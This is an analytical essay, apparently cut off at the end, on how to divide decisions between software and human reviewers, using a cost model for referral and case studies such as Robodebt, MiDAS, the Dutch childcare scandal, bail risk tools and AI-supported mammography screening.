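A badly planned division of work between people and software can be dangerous. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS adjusted the plane's stabiliser, while Boeing expected pilots to handle situations that needed judgment. The EDPS says poor training and a lack of transparency left pilots struggling to override MCAS in emergencies, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Lisanne Bainbridge had warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers tend to leave people with an arbitrary collection of tasks the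 designers couldn't automate.

### Humanwashing

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often makes software sound safer than it is, much as greenwashing makes a product sound cleaner than it is. In early work on remote-controlled machines, the phrase described an actual loop, in which sensors sent information to a person who sent commands back to the machine. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop just means telling them what is going on. Wilson and colleagues suspect humanwashing wherever the human has no evident effect on decisions.

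Green, whom they quote, goes further, arguing that human oversight policies help governments justify using flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. This can happen with a company's product too. According to the EDPS, the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, relied on oncologists to catch unsafe recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time or the understanding to challenge them.

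The usual reply is that weak review can be improved. Wilson and colleagues themselves think that people and AI could complement each other if designers focused more on what the person sees and when they can intervene. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may lack time or rely too heavily on AI, but still think the extra safeguard seems preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view.

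This reply is convincing for Leila's bank, which could easily show its clerk the disputed bill and let her approve the loan. It is much less convincing where a reviewer has no facts to check or no time to act. Better review also doesn't excuse bad software. The EDPS checklist says an organisation shouldn't deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. A deployer that relies on human review to justify its software should be able to say what share of planted errors its reviewers catch. If it has never measured this, it will struggle to rebut the charge of humanwashing.

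## Which cases go to a human, and when

Once a bank has measured how many errors its clerks catch, it can work out which files they should review. Suppose a bank refuses 20,000 loan applications a year, and 800 of those refusals are wrong. Reviewing each refusal for 15 minutes would take 5,000 hours, roughly a year's work for three people. At 30 seconds each, the reviews would take 167 hours, about a month's work for one person. The bank could also have clerks review some files thoroughly and leave the rest to the software, but then it would need a rule for choosing which files they review.

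### When a review is worth its cost

Take a single refusal that nobody has looked at yet, and call the chance that it is wrong *p*. If it is wrong, the clerk corrects it with probability *d*, her detection rate, which spares the applicant a loss of *L*. On average this is worth *pdL*. If the refusal is right, she still overturns it with probability *f*, her false override rate, and each wrong override costs *M*, mostly because the bank has lent to somebody who can't repay. On average these mistakes cost (1 − *p*)*fM*. If the review itself costs *c*, the bank should refer the file to her when

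*pdL* − (1 − *p*)*fM* > *c*

Suppose *p* is 4%, a wrong refusal costs the applicant €5,000, a wrong override costs €1,000, a review costs €30, and the clerk overturns 5% of correct refusals.

| Detection rate | Value of corrections | Cost of wrong overrides | Gain before paying for the review | Gain after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | €100 | €48 | €52 | €22 |
| 20% | €40 | €48 | −€8 | −€38 |

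The clerk in the first row performs the same as the one whose reviews raised the bank's error rate from 4% to 6.8%. Her reviews are worth paying for here because a wrong refusal does five times as much harm as a wrong override.

In the second row, the review does net harm even if it is free. A 30-second review costs the bank little, but it has this result if hurried clerks catch only 20% of the wrong refusals and still overturn 5% of the right ones.

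The rule is most useful when some files are riskier than others. Under it, the bank refers any file whose chance of error, *p*, is above (*c* + *fM*)/(*dL* + *fM*), which is about 3.1% for the better clerk. Suppose the bank ranks its refusals by risk, and the riskiest 4,000 contain 480 of the 800 wrong ones. In that group *p* is 12%, and each review gains an average of €256 before its cost. Among the other 16,000, *p* is 2%, and each review gains an average of €1 but costs €30. Reviewing only the riskiest 4,000 cuts the work to 1,000 hours and raises the yearly net gain from €440,000 to €904,000.

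It also corrects 240 wrong refusals instead of 400. For each of the other 160 corrections, clerks would have to spend 25 hours reading 100 files, and they would wrongly overturn about five correct refusals.

If a bank counts only its own money and would have earned €400 on a loan that it wrongly refused, *L* is €400 and each review loses €40 before counting the clerk's pay. The bank would therefore review nothing, although its wrong refusals cost applicants €4 million a year. This is a good economic reason to make review a legal duty.

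The burden of a review also depends on how many files are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to a queue of human experts. The best policy refers a question when the expected harm from a wrong answer outweighs the expert's time plus the extra delay for everyone further back. As the queue grows, the model answers more of the doubtful questions itself, and once the queue is full it answers all of them. The paper assumes that experts are always right, which makes referral look better than it is.

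A policy like this seems fine for a help desk. For loans, it would mean that two people with identical files got different treatment because one applied in a busy week. If the law entitles both to a review, the bank should hire more clerks or delay the decision.

### What the rule leaves out

Ray, the prisoner seeking parole, may be owed a hearing even if his score cannot be wrong, and no value of *p* or *L* can account for that.

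An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 2,000 of the refused applicants are recent immigrants, and 13% of their refusals are wrong, compared with 3% for everyone else. The overall rate is still 4%, so a bank that uses the average will treat every file alike, even though an immigrant's refusal is more than four times as likely to be a mistake. Clerks may also catch a smaller share of the wrong refusals of immigrants if they share the software's bias.

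Measuring harm in euros favours richer people. A refusal that costs a surgeon €10,000 in earnings would outrank one that costs a cleaner €1,000, even if the cleaner then loses her home. There is also no agreed euro value for a year in prison. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by listing the decisions that must always go to a person and letting deployers apply the rule only to the rest. They could also make deployers publish the values they use for *L* and *M*, so that others can dispute them.

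### How software hands over a case

The rule needs an estimate of *p* for each file, and the obvious source is the software itself. In selective prediction, software decides the cases it is most confident about and passes the rest to a person. The idea goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who in the 1950s worked out when a character-reading machine should reject a character instead of guessing. The more cases the software passes on, the fewer mistakes it should make on those it keeps.

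Selective prediction depends only on how well the software would do, while learning to defer also depends on how well the human would do. The standard rule for learning to defer, given in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), is to hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the software. Suppose the software has a 60% chance of being right about a file and the clerk has a 55% chance. Selective prediction with a 70% cut-off would send her the file, but learning to defer would not. On another file, the software has a 90% chance, but the clerk can ring the applicant and has a 97% chance, so learning to defer would send it to her.

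To learn this rule, the software needs past cases with both the expert's answer and the correct one. Training counts an error when the software keeps a case and gets it wrong, or hands over a case that the expert gets wrong. Banks often lack the correct answers, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most of this research covers one model and one human, with a rule that is fixed before the system goes live. The paper instead studies software that learns who is good at what while it is in use, and stays within limits on each person's workload.

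People's reliability changes even within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If Leila's clerk tires in a similar way, her false override rate will rise during her shift, and once it passes about 7% her reviews are no longer worth doing. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and sends her fewer cases when her accuracy starts to fall. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer on three tasks, though the experts were simulated. A bank may find it simpler to give its clerks proper breaks.

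### Confident mistakes

Leila's refusal shows why it is unsafe to refer only the cases where the software is uncertain. If the bank refers only borderline scores, such as those from 45 to 55, no clerk will see her file, because she scored 41. The software can't detect the mistake about the unpaid phone bill, because its only evidence is the record that contains the mistake.

An AI system's stated confidence is a weak signal of whether its answer is right, even when the evidence is sound. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 AI systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and had each system state its confidence. A common measure called AUROC gives the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The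 systems scored between 0.56 and 0.71, and the more accurate ones scored no higher than the others.

These differences have a large effect on staffing. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the same reliability target of 76%, humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five levels of confidence, and the only policy that met the target was to review every answer. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, but GPT-5.4's policy would still meet the target if they were right about 81% of the time, and Sonnet 5's if they were right about 68% of the time.

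Even a good signal would find only a limited number of cases where a human helps. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 members of the public on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI was wrong and the humans were right on only 8.9% of items, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to about 78%. Routing by confidence raised it to 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

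The participants weren't experts, and the study used one small model from 2025, so 8.9% is not a general limit. Specialists with their own evidence could do much better. In the study, people and the AI also tended to fail on different kinds of case. For example, people were good at noticing social manipulation, while the AI was better at technical threats. This suggests referring cases by type. Leila's bank could refer every refusal that depends on a single unpaid bill, because a clerk can check that bill.

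Small technical choices can also change which cases reach a reviewer. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy was similar across the set-ups, from 68.2% to 70.3%. But the same review rule, which flagged any answer with a score below 0.99, flagged 41.0% of answers under one set-up and 0.9% under another.

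The set-up that flagged 0.9% asked the model to reason before answering, so the score may have come from text before the final answer and not measured confidence in that answer. Agreement between set-ups was not a safe substitute, because on 191 questions all eight gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. The referrals were hypothetical, and GPT-4o is an old model. But Yorke also examined 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they leave important choices about review to the organisations involved, so a public body could truthfully say that a human checks every uncertain case while sending almost none to anyone.

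### Why some files should go to a human at random

If the clerks read only the riskiest 4,000 refusals, the bank learns almost nothing about the other 16,000. Saketos and colleagues explain how this can make a system worse. Once it overestimates the model's accuracy on one kind of case, it stops referring those cases and loses the reviews that would have corrected the estimate. Their algorithm guards against this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until experts have checked enough of its answers.

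That works if accuracy stays constant, as the analysis assumes. But a bank's applicants and the records it buys change, so the bank also needs to send clerks a random sample of the files its rule would leave out, for as long as it uses the software.

Suppose the bank samples 400 of the 16,000 files, which would take 100 hours to review at 15 minutes each. If 2% of those refusals are wrong, the sample will contain about eight errors. An ordinary clerk would find about four of them, so the bank should use its most careful reviewers or adjust for the errors that reviewers miss. If the sample turns up eight errors, the true rate is probably between 1% and 4%. That is precise enough to show whether the ranking has missed a large problem, but not to tell 2% from 3%. The clerks also shouldn't know which files came from the sample, because they would expect those to be fine.

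### Prior review or appeal

A random sample of that size has only a 2.5% chance of including Leila's file, so she will probably have to appeal. Suppose 10% of the 800 people whom the bank wrongly refused appeal, and 60% of them win. Appeals then correct 48 refusals, while prior review of every file would correct 400 if reviewers caught half of the errors. Appeals would match that only if 83% of the people wronged appealed.

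The table also assumes that 2% of the people whom the bank rightly refused appeal, and that an appeal takes 15 minutes.

| Arrangement | Files read | Hours | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every refusal | 20,000 | 5,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Prior review of the riskiest 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 240 | 560 |
| Appeal only | 464 | 116 | 48 | 752 |
| Prior review of the riskiest 4,000, then appeal | 4,436 | 1,109 | 274 | 526 |

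Appeals take about two and a half hours of clerks' time per correction, compared with twelve and a half for reviewing everything. An appeal is in effect a referral by the applicant, who often has information that the software lacks, as Leila does when she knows she paid her phone bill. In this example, 17% of appeals come from people the bank wrongly refused, although only 4% of all refusals are wrong. However, 720 of the 800 people wrongly refused never appeal.

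Real appeal rates can be about this low. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of America's public health insurance for older people, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of treatment refusals in 2023, and insurers at least partly reversed about 82% of those they appealed, according to the health research group KFF. Some of the refusals came from people rather than software. The reversal rate doesn't mean 82% of all refusals were wrong, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some send documents the insurer hadn't seen. But the 88% that nobody appealed probably included quite a few mistakes. If the 800 people in the bank example appealed and won at those rates, appeals would correct about 76 refusals.

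A deployer can't judge its software from appeals alone. If nobody appeals, the decisions may be excellent, or people may not know they can object. The random sample helps tell these apart because it includes people who didn't appeal.

### Notice and reasons

Article 22(3) of the GDPR, reproduced in *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*, gives Leila the right to human review, to give her side and to contest the refusal. It doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the team that runs the software, and it doesn't suspend the decision during the review. The GDPR's general deadline for answering requests is one month, but the deployer can extend it by two months if requests are complex or numerous.

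These rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know that software made the decision, or why it decided as it did. If Leila's letter says only that her score was too low, she can't guess that a phone bill caused it. She might well assume that she earns too little and give up.

The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in Case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet disclosed information suggesting that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

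The court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Leila might be told, "Without the unpaid phone bill, your score would have been 57." She would then see the mistake, and the clerk who heard her appeal would know what to check.

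Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to such information.

The main weakness is that the case concerned information people receive on request. A refused applicant has to know she has this right, write to the correct company and wait for a reply before she can write a useful appeal. A better rule would require the refusal letter to state the decisive facts and include a link for disputing them. This would cost little, since the software already has the facts, and it would probably increase both the number of appeals and the share that succeed. If 30% of the people wronged appealed and 70% of them won, the bank would correct 168 wrong refusals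 instead of 48.

### Suspending a decision until somebody checks it

People suffer some of the harm from a wrong decision before an appeal can reverse it. Suppose a wrong refusal costs an applicant €5,000, including €2,000 she spends on hiring a car to get to work before the appeal ends. A reversal then saves her only €3,000. In the referral rule, *L* for an appeal should therefore include only the harm that a reversal can still prevent. If a decision is irreversible, as when a state deports someone to a country where they are then killed, *L* for a later appeal is zero because the appeal can't prevent any of the harm.

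Deployers can avoid much of this harm by suspending the decision when someone appeals, until a human has reviewed it. This works well for decisions that take something away. Ana, the delivery driver, could keep working during her appeal, so she would lose nothing if she won. For people who appeal, suspension is almost as good as prior review, and clerks read far fewer files. People who don't appeal get no benefit, so suspension suits decisions that people notice quickly and can easily contest.

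It does much less for Leila, because suspending a refusal doesn't give her a loan. The bank could hold its offer open at the same interest rate, but she mostly needs a fast answer.

Suspending a decision during an appeal also gives dishonest people a reason to appeal, since a driver who did commit fraud could, for example, keep working for two more weeks. The platform could limit the damage by holding back only the disputed payments, or by reviewing appeals within a day. An immediate block may still be right if waiting could seriously hurt someone else, such as when a driver appears to be drunk, but then a person should review it within hours.

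Prompt review often takes less staff time than deployers suggest. The bank's 464 appeals a year come to about two per working day, or half an hour of a clerk's time, so it could answer most of them the same day. But individual appeals are a poor remedy when a faulty data feed produces hundreds of wrong refusals in one morning. A supervisor should then stop the software and have the bank reopen all the affected cases, including those of people who never complained.

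## Benefits, policing and courts

Someone refused by one bank can try another, but someone who claims unemployment benefit has only one agency to deal with, and nobody chooses which police force arrests them. The state can also take money it believes people owe straight from their wages and tax refunds, sometimes before they know there is a dispute.

### Robodebt's averages

Australian law bases each welfare payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, the Robodebt scheme compared the income people had reported with the yearly earnings their employers had given the tax office. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had stated, often the whole year.

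Suppose Mia is out of work from July to December, claims benefit and truthfully reports no income. From January to June she earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she was out of work. She is then told to repay some of her benefit, possibly with a 10% penalty.

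Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. According to the Royal Commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Robodebt covered 866,857 mismatches from three past years and relied on keeping staff out of the process to save money. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, the online system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

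Adding staff would not have been enough. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff handled the cases. They still relied on the tax office figures if nobody replied, so they could easily have sent Mia the same demand.

Some members of an appeals tribunal did catch the mistake, and set aside debts because an average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish them. The Royal Commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017. About 81% of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews came after that, according to figures in the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023).

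The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, while settling a court challenge. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. In 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, including cancelled and refunded debts. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion.

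The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to seek review, a body to audit automated decisions, and publication of the rules so that outside experts can examine them. It did not recommend that a human make every decision. That approach seems right for this failure, since one competent check of the averaging rule before launch could have prevented hundreds of thousands of wrong debts.

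### MiDAS, with and without investigators

Michigan's MiDAS software also averaged income. According to an earlier ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it spread a claimant's wages evenly across the weeks of a quarter, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS also decided whether people had lied.

When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. According to the court's opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, it made a finding of fraud by default if the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Certain answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to assess intention. It then issued the notices and, if nobody appealed within 30 days, began collecting the money.

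Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in 2013. In 2014 an examiner reviewed her file and opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She didn't respond. In 2015 the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted she had deleted some of the agency's emails, but ignoring an email is very weak evidence of fraud.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the fraud findings that people had not appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

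| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the better-known error rate of 93%, which Crootof and colleagues cite, came from an earlier review of 22,427 cases decided by computer. The final figure of 85% covers more cases.

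The gap between 85% and 44% is weaker evidence for human review than it looks, because it doesn't show how many errors the investigators caught. Suppose that 85 of every 100 flags sent to them were wrong, as in the computer-only group, and that they confirmed all 15 correct ones. For 44% of their findings to be wrong, they must have approved about 12 wrong flags and rejected the other 73. That is a detection rate of 86%, far better than most reviewers achieve in experiments. But if the agency sent them stronger cases, in which only 44% of flags were wrong, they could have approved every flag and produced the same figure. The agency's summary doesn't include the number of flags the investigators rejected, which is needed to choose between these explanations.

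The court found that staff could also decide cases using the software's logic trees, which treated a claimant's silence as fraud. In an interim review of cases with staff involvement, averaged wages accounted for 72% of reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Another 15% came after a conversation with the claimant produced new information. Investigators could therefore have prevented some of the false accusations by calling claimants, but would have repeated them by applying the logic trees.

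In most of the reversed cases, claimants had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat, so they could still owe money. The software may have been reasonably good at finding overpayments but terrible at finding fraud.

A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have examiners review the software's recommendations, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. Staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh. CSG also wanted the agency to change that culture, though the reluctance was probably one of the agency's better safeguards.

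Even whether a human had been involved was disputed. An agency official testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the system's log marked the steps "batch", meaning automatic, and they had taken place within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Without that log, the court would have had little evidence to contradict the official.

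The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based solely on a mismatch identified by a computer. The agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million, and a further settlement was worth $20 million, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. In the later years, software scored applications for the risk of error, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications, but the system gave no reasons for the scores.

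The rule they applied was just as harmful as the score. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs, and the authority demanded the whole year's benefit back from those who couldn't prove they had paid their full share. A parent with €200 of fees unaccounted for might have to repay €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so even a careful official who saw that a parent was honest had little room to help. Investigations of childcare agencies also brought many families under suspicion, and those investigations would have happened without any risk score.

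The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged. Of the three failures, this one is the weakest argument for simply adding a human, because officials and judges were involved throughout, and many of them treated a small paperwork mistake as a reason to demand all the money back.

### Face matches and custody forecasts

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Police ran a blurry image from the security video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams as a possible match. The match was reported only as a lead, not as grounds for an arrest. A detective put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but hadn't seen the theft. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home,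 in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

Two people had checked the match, but they relied on the same blurry video as the software. A search of a large database also tends to find people who look like the thief. Suppose the software compares an image with 10 million photos and wrongly matches one person in a million. It will find about ten innocent people, and the thief's own photo may not be in the database. A witness who then chooses from a line-up containing one of these lookalikes adds very little evidence.

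Officers could have checked where Williams was at the time of the theft. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police can no longer arrest someone based solely on a face match, or on a line-up that followed from one without other evidence. This rule is better than asking a second officer to compare the photos, because it makes the police look for evidence the software doesn't have.

Predictions about suspects are harder to check because the outcome has not happened yet. Durham police in England used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to predict whether people they had arrested would commit a serious offence, a lesser one or none over the next two years. The tool combined 509 decision trees trained on about 104,000 past custody records. Suspects rated moderate risk could join Checkpoint, a programme that let people avoid prosecution if they kept to an agreement, but those rated high risk generally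 could not.

HART's designers considered missing a dangerous person worse than a false alarm, so they built it to overestimate risk. In a test on later cases, it put about 63% of people in the right category. The custody officer made the final decision, but could hardly know whether a particular forecast was a deliberate overestimate. An officer could still cite a new circumstance, such as a job or a place in drug treatment. Durham stopped using HART in 2020, partly because keeping the model up to date took too much work.

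### What judges do with risk scores

American judges often see a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Unlike Michigan's investigators, they are independent and expect to disagree with official recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign in the research that judges rely on scores too much.

The best evidence comes from the first randomised field trial, which tested a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. They would surely have made some of the same decisions without it, so 70% overstates the tool's influence. Judges who saw the score made wrongly harsh and wrongly lenient decisions at rates not significantly different from judges who didn't, and this held across race and gender.

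The same trial suggests it was good that judges sometimes ignored the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the tool's recommendations with the decisions of judges working alone and found that the tool made more mistakes, in particular by recommending cash bail for more people who didn't need it.

Departures from a score can also be unfair. In Virginia, where a tool recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges' departures were related to age, employment and marital status, and were usually lenient. However, Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the tool's advice implied. The recommendations lost influence over time, the opposite of what would be expected from automation bias.

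Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 bail judges and found that some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances and to violent charges involving an adult victim, which the algorithm didn't consider. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers estimated that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A court that lets every judge override the algorithm will therefore get some good overrides and a larger number of bad ones.

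### The case for following the software

The strongest evidence against judges comes from Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained a machine-learning model on bail cases. In their simulations, following the model could have reduced crime among defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The model could also reduce racial disparities at the same time.

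Judges performed badly partly because they gave too much weight to the current charge. They often released high-risk people accused of minor crimes and jailed low-risk people accused of serious ones. They released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Even a model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than them, which suggests that much of the problem was inconsistency.

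These results depend on estimating what jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. If a judge jailed someone for making threats in the courtroom, a released defendant with the same written record is a poor comparison. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by using cases assigned at random to strict and lenient judges, but a simulation can't eliminate it. Courts also mostly use much simpler tools than this model. Studies of six pretrial tools found AUROC values from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than chance, so the tools make many mistakes.

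Using the same data with weaker assumptions, Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions with software where such mistakes occurred improved results. Replacing every decision had mixed effects that depended on how much one valued avoiding crime compared with avoiding detention. This supports giving software a larger role in particular kinds of bail case, though I would want a field trial before using it to jail anyone.

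Human discretion does not guarantee individual attention either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which a rule using just two factors best explained the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the judges. Asylum judges also differ greatly in how often they grant protection, even when courts assign cases at random.

Neither a judge nor a better model can remove every unfairness. Suppose a tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend and 20% of everyone else in each of two groups. If 40% of the first group reoffend, 67% of its flags are right. If 20% of the second group reoffend, only 43% of its flags are right. Making the flags equally reliable would require different error rates for the two groups. Legislators or courts have to decide whether equal error rates or equally reliable flags matter more, bearing in mind that recorded reoffending depends partly on where the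 police look.

### What the state can automate

The evidence for prior review is strongest when the state accuses someone of fraud or wants to recover a disputed benefit. A human reviewer can phone the claimant, ask an employer for weekly wages and consider whether a mistake was honest. Spending half an hour on each of Michigan's 40,195 computer-only findings would have taken about 20,000 hours, or roughly seven full-time staff over the 22 months. This would have cost little compared with what the state later paid back.

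The reviewer must be able to reject the rule's result, and an agency must not treat a failure to reply as proof. Under Robodebt and MiDAS, agencies punished people who hadn't replied, many of whom may never have seen the letter. An agency that gets no answer should have to find other evidence before it takes any money.

Police should also have independent evidence before they arrest someone identified by a face match. Judges should continue to decide whether to detain defendants, mainly because they owe defendants a hearing and reasons, as the evidence that judges predict better than software is weak. Automatic release of low-risk defendants is worth testing for minor charges, though a wrong release can hurt somebody else.

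Granting a benefit is usually safer to automate than refusing one. When reliable records confirm that a claimant meets fixed conditions, human review adds delay and may add mistakes. For some visitor visas, Canada's immigration department already lets software approve an applicant's eligibility in routine cases, but only an officer can refuse it.

This arrangement has two weak points. The first is that an agency may later decide the software paid too much and demand the money back. Robodebt and the Dutch affair both harmed people by reopening payments the recipients had already spent. A state that grants benefits automatically should therefore bear the cost of its mistakes unless it can show the claimant misled it. Having staff check a random sample of approvals would help it find those mistakes early.

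The second is what happens to people the software doesn't approve. They wait longer, and an officer who knows that the software has approved the easy cases may expect to refuse the rest. The agency should hide the failed check from the officer where it can, and publish waiting times and refusal rates by group. If people of one nationality nearly always end up in the slow queue, the software is making adverse decisions about them even though it never refuses anyone.

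## Diagnosis, treatment and insurance cover

Suppose Helen, 72, has a routine mammogram, and a radiologist or a program decides whether it shows cancer. A year later she breaks her hip, and a doctor chooses a treatment. She then goes to a nursing facility for rehabilitation, and her insurer decides how many days it will pay for. Software can make or influence all three decisions, but each decision needs different limits. A missed cancer usually shows itself later, so a hospital can measure how often its radiologists or programs are wrong. The best treatment for Helen's hip depends partly on what she wants. The insurer saves money by refusing to pay, at least in the short run.

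### Fewer radiologists per scan

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of mammography screening (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In one group, AI software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as in traditional screening.

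The figures below come from summaries by The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, HealthDay (2026) and epocrates.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

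The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in cancers between screenings was not. The fall was a difference of about 82 women against 93, which chance could easily produce. The trial aimed to show that AI support was no worse than two radiologists on this measure, and it succeeded.

The sensitivity figures also need careful reading. Working backwards from the table, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. AI screening therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would have surfaced later or never. Finding them early could save lives, but it could also mean treating some women for cancers that would never have harmed them. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer invasive and fewer large cancers between screenings.

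ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that interim results showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. If that figure counts readings, nearly nine in ten scans went to a single radiologist. The software decided how much attention each scan got, but a radiologist still looked at every one. The results include any cancers that radiologists overlooked because the software misled them, as happened to the British readers in the experiment on wrong advice.

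### Normal scans that no radiologist sees

A screening programme could let software clear the least risky scans by itself. A study from the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm found that two radiologists, one radiologist with AI, and AI alone performed about equally well, according to AuntMinnie.

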